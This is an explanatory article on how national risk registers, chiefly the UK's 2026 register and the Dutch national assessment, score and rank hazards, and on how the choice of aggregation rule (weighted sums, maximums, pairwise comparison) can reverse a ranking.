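# How risk registers rank hazards: national registers and AI developers' risk lists

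## What is a risk register, and what is its ranking used for?

A risk register is a maintained list of risks that gives each one an owner and an assessment of how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Businesses keep registers of threats to their projects, and since the late 2000s many governments have kept one for emergencies that could disrupt a whole country, such as pandemics, floods, power failures and terrorist attacks. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, often called labs, keep shorter lists of the dangers their models could pose.

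No government or company can prepare equally for everything, so those who compile a risk register must rank its entries, or at least decide which to keep. Readers tend to assume the resulting list ranks hazards by how dangerous they are. How far that is true depends on what the underlying numbers measure and how the compilers intended the list to be used.

### From hazard to shortlist

The European Commission wrote its *Risk Assessment and Mapping Guidelines for Disaster Management* (2010) to make its member states' assessments easier to compare. The guidelines define a hazard as a dangerous phenomenon, substance, activity or condition that may cause death, damage or disruption. A risk combines the consequences of a hazardous event with the likelihood that it will happen. A river that floods an empty valley every spring is a hazard, but it poses little risk because there is little there to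 harm. Likelihood here means the chance of the event within a stated period, and impact means the harm it would cause.

Assessors score impact on several criteria, each of which is a kind of harm, such as deaths, economic cost or environmental damage. The Commission groups these harms under three headings (human; economic and environmental; political and social). The Dutch government's manual for running its assessment, *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*, has ten criteria, from fatalities to violation of the democratic system. A domain is a class of risks, such as cyber, biological or societal risks. A cyber attack on a water company belongs to the cyber domain but may still score on the criterion of deaths. Some assessments cover only one domain. For example, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), from the UK's public health agency (UKHSA), covers health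 risks in more detail than the national register can.

An inventory is meant to list every known risk in a field. A register is more selective, and a shortlist is a smaller set of risks chosen from an inventory or register for attention, planning or money.

Infectious disease is an example of a risk that appears on successively shorter lists. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2010), the second public edition of the UK register, counted more than 30 new or newly recognised infections worldwide in 25 years. A national register has no room for an entry on each of these and all the older ones, so its compilers write scenarios that each represent many possible events. The UK register of July 2026 has one entry for a pandemic from an as yet unknown pathogen ("disease X") and another for a smaller outbreak of an emerging disease such as Ebola. According to the UK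 government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register holds 95 risks, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The guide groups the "most significant" risks under twelve headings, with the pandemic first, and then lists six "spotlight" risks for which it suggests preparations. The pandemic is on all of these lists, while heatwaves and digital failure are among the twelve headings but not the six spotlight risks.

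Each narrowing of the list needs a rule or a decision. The Commission proposed that national assessments consider, at a minimum, hazards expected about once a century or more often that would affect more than 50 people, cost over €100 million and have a political or social impact in the second-highest class. It also wanted them to consider rarer events, such as volcanic eruptions and tsunamis, if these could cost more than 0.6% of national income. The Dutch manual leaves more to judgement. A steering group of senior officials chooses which themes to develop in each cycle, sometimes from a longlist drawn up by a network of research institutes. The analysts then agree with the ministries how severe each scenario should be. They can write a grave and less likely version, a milder and more likely one, or something in between. This choice is made before scoring and can substantially change where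 a hazard ranks.

### One entry on a risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other, and each risk goes into one cell. The UK's grid has five bands each way, with 5 the highest. For the 2026 pandemic entry, government assessors put the chance at between 5% and 25% over five years (band 4) and judged the impact catastrophic (band 5).

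That 5–25% is the chance of a pandemic in which up to half of the population falls ill, not the chance of any pandemic. The Cabinet Office wrote in 2010 that the 2009 swine flu pandemic had been less severe than the worst case for which the government plans. The Commission's guidelines quote an international standard that says the likelihood must be that of the consequences the assessor has chosen. Otherwise, the assessor would be giving a rare, severe event the likelihood of a common, mild one.

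In the 2026 matrix, the pandemic shares its cell with one other risk, a failure of water infrastructure with loss of drinking water. The BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from a professional body for business continuity, describes the two as the most severe risks now facing the country. The matrix supports that description but gives no reason to rank either risk above the other.

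### Scores and quantities

The numbers on the grid are ordinal scores, which give only an order, so arithmetic on them is not meaningful. A 4 is worse than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3. Renaming the bands A to E would lose no information. Multiplication does make sense for a ratio quantity, which has a true zero. For example, 200 deaths are twice as many as 100.

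The UK's likelihood scores are not proportional to the probabilities they represent. Band 2 runs from 0.2% to 1% and band 4 from 5% to 25%, so when the score doubles, the probability rises 25-fold. The top band begins at 25%, so a score of 5 does not mean near certainty. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that all the risks in the assessment are relatively unlikely. It gives two reasons for using a five-point scale, like-for-like comparison and easier display, neither of which requires multiplying the scores.

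The Commission's guidelines measure human impact by the number of people affected and economic impact in euros, but they put political and social impact in classes from 1 (limited) to 5 (catastrophic). To add a class 4 loss of public order to 300 serious injuries, a government must first decide how many injuries are equivalent to that loss of order. The Commission advises governments to keep a separate matrix for each category available, even where they also combine them.

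With ratio quantities one can calculate expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of an event that would kill 1,000 people gives:

0.10 × 1,000 = 100 expected deaths.

The Commission gives the example of two kinds of storm. One does €10 million of damage and comes about once a year, while the other does €350 million and comes about once in 35 years. Each averages €10 million of damage a year, and under the guidelines one may treat them as the same risk. A finance ministry might still treat them differently, because the second storm brings a single bill 35 times as large. Expected harm does not reflect that difference, and whether it should is a question about values.

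*National disaster risk assessments in Europe* (Pursiainen and Rød, 2021) calls likelihood times consequences the most simplistic definition of risk. Multiplying the two works when the size of the harm does not depend on how likely the event is. It works less well when preparation changes the harm, as when public advice before a heatwave saves lives. For such cases, the European Commission treats risk as a function of the probability of the hazard, the exposure (the people and property in its path) and the vulnerability (how easily they are harmed).

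A cell on a matrix gives only a rough idea of expected harm. Suppose the pandemic scenario would cause 750,000 deaths, the upper figure the Cabinet Office gave for pandemic influenza in 2010. Expected deaths would be 37,500 at a 5% chance and 187,500 at a 25% chance. Both results fit the same cell, and the 750,000 figure may also be wrong.

### Four uses for one order

In 2010, the Cabinet Office saw emergency planners as the main readers of its risk register. It argued that a register helps them decide which emergencies to plan for. It also noted that people caught in an emergency mostly have to deal with its consequences, and that very different emergencies share many of those. This weakens the case for caring about exact rank. A hospital without electricity faces much the same problems whether a storm or a cyber attack caused the outage. The UK government still works this way in 2026,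 with national stockpiles and response teams that serve for many kinds of emergency. Planners who work this way need to know which consequences recur across the list and how bad they could get. A backup generator may be worth buying because of ten mid-ranked risks, even if the top-ranked risk wouldn't cut the power.

In the Dutch government's *National Security Strategy and Work programme 2007-2008*, the Cabinet wanted a method to help it choose which risks to reduce and where to spend scarce funds. The size of a risk is a poor guide to these choices on its own. Suppose one risk has 1,000 expected deaths and another has 200, and £100 million would prevent either 1% of the deaths from the first or 25% of those from the second. The money would save 10 lives if spent on the first risk and 50 if spent on the second, though any register would rank the first higher. An ordinal ranking is even less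 useful for this purpose because it does not show how far apart the two risks are.

The Dutch method partly deals with this by following the ranking with what its manual calls a capability analysis. A working group compares what a scenario would require with the people, machinery, knowledge, skills and agreements the country already has. The Cabinet then decides which of these to strengthen. This is more useful for setting a budget than the ranking alone, although identifying a gap in capability doesn't show how much it would cost to close.

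The Cabinet also decides who will be responsible for the strengthening. The ranking hardly matters for this decision, because the sixtieth risk needs an owner as much as the first. The Cabinet needs a complete list with clear boundaries between entries, so that two departments do not each assume the other is handling a risk. A shortlist is unsuitable, and could do harm if officials take a risk's absence from it as permission to stop watching that risk.

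People can use a public register's ranking to see what sort of thing to prepare for, but they can't learn from it what the government fears most, because it is incomplete. When the first UK register appeared in August 2008, BBC News reported that officials insisted they had not meant it to rank dangers by priority, while its own security correspondent thought it clear that pandemic flu came out on top. CIDRAP News' *Britain ranks flu pandemic among top threats* (2008) put the ranking in its headline, although the register gave only comparative likelihoods and no numerical probabilities. The officials had a point, because the public order came from a confidential assessment and didn't match it exactly. In the 2010 edition, the Cabinet Office warned that exact comparison was impossible because each group on the chart loosely stood for several specific risks in the confidential version. That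 edition also left out some risks for reasons of national security, including a terrorist attack with a nuclear device.

Households also need information that a national ranking leaves out, mainly where they live in relation to the hazard and what they could do about it. Coastal flooding has a single position on the national chart but is irrelevant to a family on a hill, so the Cabinet Office referred readers to local registers. The intended audience has since narrowed. The 2010 edition had a chapter of advice for individuals and families, but the web page for the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) describes the register as aimed at risk and resilience practitioners and points households to a separate site.

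### A short history

The modern national ranking is less than twenty years old. In 2007 the Dutch government approved a strategy based on multi-criteria analysis, in which assessors score every threat on several kinds of harm and then combine the scores (Pruyt and Wijnmalen, 2010, *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands*). The UK already had a confidential assessment, and in 2008 it published a register for the first time (UK government, 2013, *National Risk Register (NRR) of Civil Emergencies*, a web page that collects the early editions). By 2013 there were national assessments across Europe and in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, and regional ones for more than 100 Dutch or British provinces and counties (Vlek, 2013, *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*).

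The European Union helped spread national risk assessments through a 2013 decision that required member states to send the Commission a summary of theirs by December 2015 and every three years after that. Pursiainen and Rød report that the Commission's first overview, in 2014, drew on 18 national assessments, and its second, in 2017, on 31. Most of these assessments are not public. The two researchers could find only eight, and judged that even those defined risk inconsistently. In the Netherlands, the research institutes have continued the work. The *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2023), by the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts, still has the purpose that the government gave the method in 2007, which is to describe the main risks for a national security strategy.

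AI developers began publishing risk lists in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December. Both tie safeguards to particular dangerous abilities of a model.

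## How does the UK place a hazard on its national register?

Departments score hazards for the National Security Risk Assessment, the confidential assessment behind the UK's public register. Those scores determine where the hazards appear on the public chart.

The Cabinet Office described the scoring method in detail for the 2023 register. Assessors still use seven criteria of impact (the UK calls them dimensions), two time periods and a five-by-five matrix, according to the UK government's guide to the 2026 edition. The failure of water infrastructure with loss of drinking water is a useful example. In the July 2026 edition, the government raised the impact score for this entry and added an entry for a cyber attack on the water system, which assessors judge over a different period.

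### Writing the scenario

Every risk has a lead government department, normally the one that handles the subject day to day. In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, the Cabinet Office makes this department responsible for scoring the risk and making sure plans for it exist. The people who score a risk therefore know the subject, but they also have an interest in the result, because a high score helps a department ask for money and a low one makes gaps in its planning look less serious.

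The department first needs an event specific enough to score. "Loss of drinking water" could mean a burst main that leaves one street dry for an afternoon, or hundreds of thousands of customers without water for weeks. The burst main needs no national plan, and assessors can always imagine a shortage worse than the larger one. The government therefore asks for a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk after assessors have excluded highly unlikely ones. For river flooding, this is a flood that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

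Assessors use their judgement to decide how unlikely a version of the risk must be before they set it aside. As in the Dutch method, that choice can change where the risk ranks. The department also has to choose the right kind of event. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that it based its pandemic scenario on influenza before Covid-19, and it has since widened its approach to cover all five routes of transmission.

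Assessors write more than one scenario for a hazard when the impacts or the necessary planning would differ substantially, and the register marks these scenarios with letters. Flooding has three, for the coast, rivers and surface water. A national power outage (entry 25a) has an impact score of 5, while the other scenario under the same number, 25b, scores 3.

### Estimating the likelihood

For an accident such as a water failure, the department uses data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. Past frequency is less helpful for a deliberate attack, since attackers can change their plans. The Cabinet Office explains that assessors weigh an attacker's intent against the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability. They also turn this judgement into a percentage so that they can put attacks and accidents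 on the same chart, but for attacks the percentage is the chance over two years.

The table gives the five likelihood bands. The last column converts a two-year chance into a five-year one, assuming the rate of attacks stays constant.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the assessment period | Five-year equivalent of a two-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
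| 3 | 1–5% | 2.5–12% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 12–51% |
| 5 | over 25% | over 51% |

The verbal labels for these bands are easy to misread. In its guide, the government calls a 5–25% likelihood "High". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a news report on the 2026 edition, gives the label for the same band as "highly unlikely". Both are defensible, because a 10% chance is high for a national emergency but still means the emergency will probably not happen in the period.

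The difference between the two periods matters more than the labels. Suppose analysts put the chance of some attack at 4% over two years, which gives it a likelihood score of 3. The chance of no attack in those two years is 96%. Five years is two and a half times as long, so at a constant rate the chance of at least one attack in five years is:

1 − 0.96^2.5 ≈ 0.097, or about 9.7%.

An accident with a 9.7% chance over five years would score 4, which puts it one column further along the chart than the attack, even though the two are equally frequent.

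This does not happen to every attack. One with a 1.5% chance over two years has about a 3.7% chance over five, and both figures fall in band 3. The score would rise from 2 to 3 if the two-year chance is between 0.4% and 1%, from 3 to 4 if it is between about 2% and 5%, and from 4 to 5 if it is between about 11% and 25%. The error always understates how likely attacks are compared with accidents.

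The government uses the shorter period for malicious threats because they can change much more quickly than natural hazards or accidents. An estimate of what a hostile state will do in five years may be worth very little. The calculation above only puts the current rates in the same unit, which the government could do by stating every chance per year. It need not be a forecast, so it doesn't depend on the rates staying constant, which the government is unwilling to assume.

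The two water entries have the same likelihood score but cover different periods. Assessors put the accidental failure at 5–25% over five years. Infosecurity Magazine reports the same range for the cyber attack, which is assessed over two years because it is a malicious risk. The annual chance is therefore roughly 1–6% for the accident and 3–13% for the attack. Although these ranges overlap, the attack is probably more frequent, which a reader comparing only the scores would miss.

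### Scoring seven kinds of harm

The department next estimates the scenario's impact by scoring each of the seven dimensions from 0 to 5, according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm.

| Dimension | What assessors consider |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Deaths, injuries and illness (including effects on mental health), and the need for evacuation and shelter |
| Behaviour | Changes in how people act, and public outrage |
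| Essential services | Disruption to healthcare, transport, education, finance, food, water, energy, telecommunications, emergency services and government |
| Economy | Economic damage, including lost working hours |
| Environment | Damage to the environment |
| Security | Effects on police, armed forces, borders and criminal justice |
| International | Damage to the UK's relations and influence, to development work and to international law, as well as displacement and migration |

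A long loss of water would count under several of these. The guide to the 2026 edition describes an immediate danger to public health from the loss of water and sewerage. Schools, hospitals and care homes would struggle to function, although some could stay open with tankers or bottled water. If the outage lasted for weeks or months, the authorities might have to consider moving people to places that still had water. Most of the harm comes from people and institutions being unable to do things that require water.

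The government publishes example figures for deaths, casualties and economic cost to make the scores comparable. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an impact of 3, or "moderate", means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of up to hundreds of millions of pounds. The scale is logarithmic, so each step represents a multiple of the harm at the step below. The highest score is 5, or "catastrophic", so a pandemic that killed hundreds of thousands of people could score no higher than an event that only just qualified for a 5.

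Two of the method's rules limit what the scores cover. First, assessors concentrate on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. The 2026 register gives a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies an impact score of 4, which is below catastrophic, because the score mainly reflects the consequences for Britain. Second, assessors identify groups that would suffer disproportionately, such as people who depend on powered medical equipment in a blackout, but record this in words alongside the seven scores. This information can change how officials plan for a risk without changing the risk's position on the matrix.

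### Turning seven scores into one

The matrix allows only one impact score per risk, so the government has to reduce seven scores to one. In its 2023 account of the method, the Cabinet Office says only that the scores are "combined". The 2026 guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. This rules out a plain average, in which six low scores could offset a single 5.

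However, it doesn't specify which rule assessors use. They might take the highest of the seven scores, or average the scores after giving extra weight to the high ones. Suppose one risk scores 5 on essential services and 1 on everything else, while another scores 4 on all seven. If only the highest score counts, the first risk ranks above the second by 5 to 4. A weighted average could put the second risk first, depending on the weights. Anyone who wanted to check the government's ranking would need to know which rule it uses.

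The government says it raised the water entry to 5 because further analysis found much more significant effects on essential services than it had expected, and it names no other dimension. If assessors had raised only the essential services score, from 4 to 5, a plain average would have gone up by one-seventh of a point, which would rarely be enough to move a risk into a new row. The change fits better with a rule under which the worst dimension alone, or almost alone, determines the score. This inference is uncertain because a longer loss of hospital services would also cause more deaths, so assessors may have raised the human welfare score at the same time.

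### Expert challenge and confidence

People outside the department review a score before it becomes final. For the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office set up review groups of internal and external experts. Some groups covered a type of risk, such as cyber attacks, while others covered a type of impact across many risks, such as disruption to essential services. By 2026 the reviewers included people from industry, charities, universities and local bodies, and every panel had an independent chair.

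The groups that look at one type of impact are especially important for a ranking because they can compare scores across departments. A department that scores only its own risks cannot tell whether another department would give a 3 to an impact it scored as a 4. For example, water failures and power cuts can both close hospitals, and a group that reads both assessments can notice if one department has treated the closure as more serious than the other did. The Cabinet Office lists resolving such inconsistencies among the experts' tasks. Experts also add missing information, point out uncertainties and challenge the assessment, but the department still owns the risk.

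Each likelihood and impact score also gets a confidence rating, which depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the result. In the register's summary of each risk, lines extend from the plotted point to show the uncertainty. For a widespread digital outage, a new entry in 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. The outage could therefore belong in any of nine of the matrix's 25 cells, and those nine contain about half of all the points on the 2026 matrix. The summary chart leaves out the uncertainty lines, so the outage's position looks as precise as any other risk's.

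### The July 2026 matrix

The government published the current register, which lists 95 risks, on 14 July 2026. The previous edition, the *National Risk Register 2025*, listed 89 and was the first to draw on what the government calls a dynamic assessment, in which departments review risks more regularly. According to the Cabinet Office press release *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the government added seven risks, and it removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies because the UK now relies less on them.

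Several additions followed real events. The entry for digital resilience failure draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, and the entry for a cyber attack on water infrastructure draws on reported attacks against the sector. Other additions cover interference in the democratic process, disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. Additions partly reflect what assessors have recently had reason to think about, so a longer register does not by itself mean that the country has become more dangerous. The score for water failure rose because the government changed its estimate of what a failure would do, not because the pipes deteriorated between editions.

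No risk occupies the top corner of the matrix, where both scores would be 5. These are the highest occupied cells with a likelihood score of 3 or more whose entries the government names in its guide:

| Impact | Likelihood | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water; pandemic |
| 4 | 5 | Terrorist attacks in publicly accessible locations |
| 4 | 4 | Low temperatures and snow; outbreak of emerging infectious disease; severe space weather; accidental disruption of space services; deliberate disruption of space services; disruption to data infrastructure; digital resilience failure |
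| 4 | 3 | Coastal, river and surface water flooding; heatwave; gas supply disruption; conventional attacks on infrastructure; nuclear miscalculation abroad; one type of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack |

Four other entries have an impact score of 5 but a lower likelihood than the pandemic and water failure. They include the national power outage and an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

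The matrix has no rule for ranking two hazards when one has the higher impact and the other the higher likelihood. For example, terrorist attacks in public places are more likely than a pandemic but would do less harm. Which ranks higher depends on how much extra likelihood makes up for a step down in impact.

The government says it based the guide's list of the "most significant" risks on likelihood and impact, but the list does not follow directly from the matrix. It includes cyber attacks, which score 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, but leaves out two entries with the same impact and a higher likelihood. It also includes only one of three risks that share a cell in the catastrophic row. These choices show that somebody exercised judgement after the scoring, and the government may have good reasons for them, such as wanting to cover different kinds of emergency.

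### Secret risks and shared points

In its annual resilience statement, published in Parliament's official record (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2026), the government described the 2026 register as a summary of "all but the most sensitive, classified risks". The guide adds that some highly sensitive areas related to conflict are either unpublished or not listed individually. If a hazard is missing, readers can't tell whether the government considers it minor or too sensitive to mention.

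The government has also continued to plot some sensitive risks in groups, as it did in 2010. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) gives terrorist attacks on crowded places as an example. The Cabinet Office said in 2023 that it plotted each group at the average of the likelihood and impact scores of the risks in it.

An average of this kind can hide the most severe risk in a group. Suppose the government groups one catastrophic attack, which scores 5 for impact, with three moderate attacks that each score 3. The average is 3.5, and readers cannot tell from the plotted point that one of the four attacks would be catastrophic.

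Averaging likelihoods causes a different problem. If one attack has a 10% chance (score 4) and another has a 0.5% chance (score 2), their average score is 3, which stands for 1–5%. But the chance that at least one of them happens is at least 10%, so a planner who reads the point as the chance of an attack from that group would underestimate it.

The government still seems to plot some risks together in the 2026 edition, because the matrix in the guide has 73 labels for the register's 95 risks. Eight of the labels are extra lettered scenarios. The other 65 are numbers for the 87 standalone risks, which leaves 22 without a separate number. Some of the 22 probably share a point with others, and some may have no point at all. For example, the guide gives no matrix number for a conventional attack on the UK mainland and refers readers to a chapter of the register instead.

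Cyber attacks seem to share an averaged score. In the guide, the government gives them a single number, 11, and plots it at a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. Infosecurity Magazine reports the same scores for all three new cyber entries, which concern data centres, a water company and police systems. The three could have received identical scores separately, but because the targets are so different, a shared average is at least as plausible.

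Accidental loss of the water supply has an impact of 5 and the cyber attack an impact of 3, even though the cyber scenario involves major disruption to a large population's water and wastewater services, and recovery could take several months. The attack may be less harmful, perhaps because the scenario involves only one company. But if the 3 is an average for many kinds of cyber attack, it does not measure the harm from this one, so the gap is not evidence that the accident would be worse.

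## How can scores on several criteria be combined, and does the rule change the order?

The UK government does not specify how it combines scores on several criteria into one score or ranking. The choice of this aggregation rule can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the scores.

Take three invented hazards, each with scores from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

| Hazard | Deaths | Economic cost | Environmental damage | Disruption to services |
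|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Hazard A could be a cloud of toxic gas that is released over a crowded district and clears within hours. Hazard B does moderate harm of every kind. Hazard C could be an oil spill that closes a major port and ruins a coastline but kills hardly anyone.

### Weighted sums and maximums

In a weighted sum, assessors multiply each score (s) by the weight of its criterion (w) and add the results:

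total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄, where the weights add up to 1.

With equal weights, the plain averages are 2 for A, 3 for B and 2.75 for C, so the order is B, C, A. Anyone who uses this rule accepts that less harm of one kind can make up for more harm of another, at a rate the weights set. With equal weights, a drop from 2 to 1 on environmental damage offsets a rise from 4 to 5 on deaths.

People who think deaths matter more can give them more weight. If deaths count double, the totals for A, B and C become 2.6, 3 and 2.4, and the order is B, A, C. Hazard A comes first only if deaths have more than three times the weight of each of the other criteria.

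The maximum rule takes a hazard's highest score and ignores the rest:

total = max(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄).

The order is now A, C, B. Under this rule, low scores on other criteria cannot offset a catastrophic score on one. But the rule separates hazards poorly. A hazard that scored 5 on all four criteria would tie with A, although it would be far worse.

### Adding up the harm itself

Many impact scales are logarithmic, like the UK's. If each step multiplies the harm by ten, assessors can convert each score back to a quantity of harm (q) before adding:

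q = 10^(s−1), and total = q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄.

A score of 1 stands for one unit of harm and a score of 5 for 10,000 units. The totals are 10,003 for A, 400 for B and 2,011 for C, so the order is A, C, B. This calculation assumes that one unit of harm is equally bad on every criterion.

Converting everything to money replaces that assumption with explicit prices:

total = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + p₄q₄, where p is the price of one unit of each harm.

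If all the prices are equal, the order is again A, C, B. Hazard C overtakes A only if a unit on the deaths criterion is worth less than about a fifth of a unit on the others. People can challenge prices in a way they can't challenge weights on scores, because they can compare prices with what a government already spends to prevent a death on the roads. A total in money can also be compared directly with the cost of prevention. The objection is that some harms have no credible price. A Dutch method guide, Programma Nationale Veiligheid's *Nationale Risicobeoordeling Leidraad Methode 2008* (2008), gives damage to the country's image as an example.

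### Comparing hazards in pairs

Outranking methods compare hazards in pairs instead of converting their scores to quantities. For each pair, assessors add up the weights of the criteria on which the first hazard scores higher, then subtract the weights of those on which the second scores higher. A hazard's final score is the sum of its results against all the others.

If each criterion has a weight of 1, hazard A scores −2 against B because it wins on deaths but loses on the other three criteria. It scores −2 against C for the same reason. B and C each win two criteria against the other, so they score 0 in that comparison. The totals are −4 for A and +2 for both B and C, so B and C tie for first place.

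This rule suits ordinal scores because it uses only their order, but it ignores how far one hazard outscores another. Hazard A would keep the same rank if its score for deaths were 4 instead of 5, even though that would mean a tenth of the deaths on a scale where each point is a tenfold increase.

The order of two hazards can also depend on a third, even when assessors have learned nothing new about the first two. Adding a hazard with scores of 2, 3, 3 and 3 moves B ahead of C, while adding one with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 1 instead moves C ahead of B. This is a serious drawback for a register that gains and loses entries with every edition.

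| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2 | 3 | 2.75 | B, C, A |
| Average with deaths counted double | 2.6 | 3 | 2.4 | B, A, C |
| Maximum | 5 | 3 | 4 | A, C, B |
| Sum of quantities (tenfold steps) | 10,003 | 400 | 2,011 | A, C, B |
| Pairwise comparison | −4 | +2 | +2 | B and C tie, then A |

### Why an average favours evenly spread harm

Hazard A does 25 times as much harm as B on the tenfold scale, yet the plain average puts B first and A last. This is because every step up the scale adds the same amount to the average, even though going from 1 to 2 adds 9 units of harm and going from 4 to 5 adds 9,000. Hazard B scores two steps above the bottom on three criteria and A does so on none, which outweighs A's two extra steps on deaths.

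In mathematical terms, adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them:

average score = 1 + log₁₀ of the fourth root of (q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄).

The geometric mean of the four harms is the fourth root of their product. It equals the ordinary mean when all four harms are the same size and falls further below it the more they differ. The geometric mean is 100 for B, about 56 for C and 10 for A.

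If each step multiplied the harm by less than about 1.4, adding quantities would give the same order as the plain average. With a factor between about 1.4 and 2, C comes first. With any factor above 2, the order is A, C, B.

A government might have a reason to rank hazards higher when their harm is spread evenly across the criteria. A hazard that fills hospitals, closes ports and cuts off power makes demands on many departments at once, and it may threaten public order in a way that a single large loss does not. But someone would have to argue for that preference and choose its strength, whereas averaging logarithmic scores introduces it without anyone having decided on it.

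### Ten Dutch criteria and five letters

The Dutch government published the arithmetic behind its national assessment, so readers can see how a scenario's scores determine its rank. The guide by Programma Nationale Veiligheid, the government's national security programme, divides five interests that the state wants to protect into ten criteria.

| Security interest | Criteria | Share of total if all ten criteria have equal weight |
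|---|---|---|
| Territorial | Loss of territory; damage to international position | 20% |
| Physical | Deaths; serious injuries and chronic illness; lack of basic necessities | 30% |
| Economic | Cost | 10% |
| Ecological | Long-term damage to the environment and nature | 10% |
| Social and political stability | Disruption of daily life; damage to the democratic system; public fear and anger | 30% |

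Experts give a scenario a letter on each criterion, from A (limited) to E (catastrophic), or no letter if the criterion does not apply. These letters are unrelated to hazards A, B and C above. For deaths, A means fewer than 10 and E means more than 10,000. For cost, A means less than €50 million and E means more than €50 billion. Each boundary between letters is ten times the previous one.

The bands contain implicit value judgements. The boundary between A and B is 10 deaths or €50 million, and the boundary between D and E is 10,000 deaths or €50 billion. The ratio at every boundary is €5 million per death, so a government that gives the two criteria equal weight in effect values a life at €5 million.

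The criterion for fear and anger implies a stranger equivalence. A scenario in which more than 100,000 people avoid public places for a day or two scores a C, the same letter as 100 to 1,000 immediate deaths. In *Van Vitaal Belang*, a master's thesis on the Dutch method, Nas (2019) makes a similar complaint about the rules for critical infrastructure. One threshold in those rules is emotional problems among more than 100,000 people, and he points out that a cup final between Ajax and Feyenoord could meet it because so many fans of the losing club would be upset.

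Assessors use several of the rules described above within single criteria. For cost, they add property damage, health costs, financial losses and the expense of the response, all in euros. For deaths, they score those within a year separately from those up to 20 years later, lower the later score by one letter unless it is already at the bottom of the scale, and keep the higher of the two scores. A chemical accident that killed 900 people at once would score a C. If it killed another 9,000 over the next two decades, those deaths would also score a C, so the combined score would still be C. If assessors added the deaths instead, the total would double even if each later death counted for only a tenth as much.

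### From ten letters to one number

To combine the ten letters, analysts first convert each to a number. In the standard conversion, each letter is worth three times the one before it, so A is 1/81, B is 1/27, C is 1/9, D is 1/3 and E is 1. Analysts then take the weighted sum and plot it as a percentage of the highest possible total.

One of the guide's example scenarios has an E for disruption of daily life, a D for cost and an A for fear and anger, with no letter on the other seven criteria. With a weight of 10% for each criterion, its total is:

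0.1 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/81) ≈ 0.135, or 13.5% of the maximum.

A scenario with a C on all ten criteria would get 11.1%, so it would rank lower. If the letters instead had evenly spaced values from 0.2 to 1, the first scenario would get 20% and the second 60%.

The Dutch rule counts each letter three times as much as the one before. For deaths and cost, each letter stands for about ten times as much harm as the one before, so the rule falls between averaging the letters and adding up the harms. Since three is close to the square root of ten, the rule roughly adds up the square roots of the harms. If one event causes a hundred times as many deaths as another, its deaths count about nine times as much. This is a defensible compromise for a government that wants large harms to dominate without ignoring how many criteria an event affects, but other factors would be just as defensible. The Dutch government's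 2012 manual calls the factor a methodological choice and tests the alternatives.

Weighting every criterion equally is also a choice. Physical security gets 30% of the total and economic security 10% only because the designers divided physical security into three criteria and kept economic security as one. If each of the five interests got 20%, the weight on cost would double and the weight on deaths would fall from 10% to 6.7%. Splitting cost into three criteria could triple its influence without any discussion of how much money matters.

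### Testing the Dutch order

The designers expected people to disagree about the weights, so they wrote four alternative profiles based on broad outlooks on life. An individualist who trusts markets gives cost 19% of the weight and the environment 2%, while an egalitarian gives them 4% and 13%. The other two are a fatalist who wants a safe and closed region, and a traditionalist who cares most about the local community. Analysts also varied all the weights and scores at random over many runs (Monte Carlo simulation) and recorded when the order changed.

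The 2008 guide adds two methods that do not turn letters into values. In one, Evamix, analysts compare scenarios in pairs as described above. In the other, they award gold, silver and bronze medals based on each letter and the importance of its criterion, then count the medals. Counting medals does not always give a complete order, and the designers used this method partly to find scenarios that are hard to compare.

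The table shows the results of applying the rules, with equal weights, to the invented scores the guide gives for 13 example scenarios.

| Rule | Top three scenarios | Rank of scenario VII | Rank of scenario XIII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, each letter worth three times the last | IV, V, II | 9th | 7th |
| Weighted sum, each letter worth ten times the last | IV, V, II | 9th | 7th |
| Weighted sum, evenly spaced letters | IV, V, II | 6th | 11th |
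| Pairwise comparison | IV, V, II | 6th | 13th |

The top three scenarios are the same under all four rules, because each scores an E on at least five criteria. Further down, the rule changes the order considerably. Scenario XIII, which has an E for daily life and a D for cost, is in the middle of the list under the standard rule but last in the pairwise comparison, where its seven blank criteria count against it and its E gets no extra weight for severity. Scenario VII, which has three Ds and no E, ranks higher in the pairwise comparison than under the standard rule. The maximum rule would be of little use here, because eight of the 13 scenarios have at least one E and would tie for first place.

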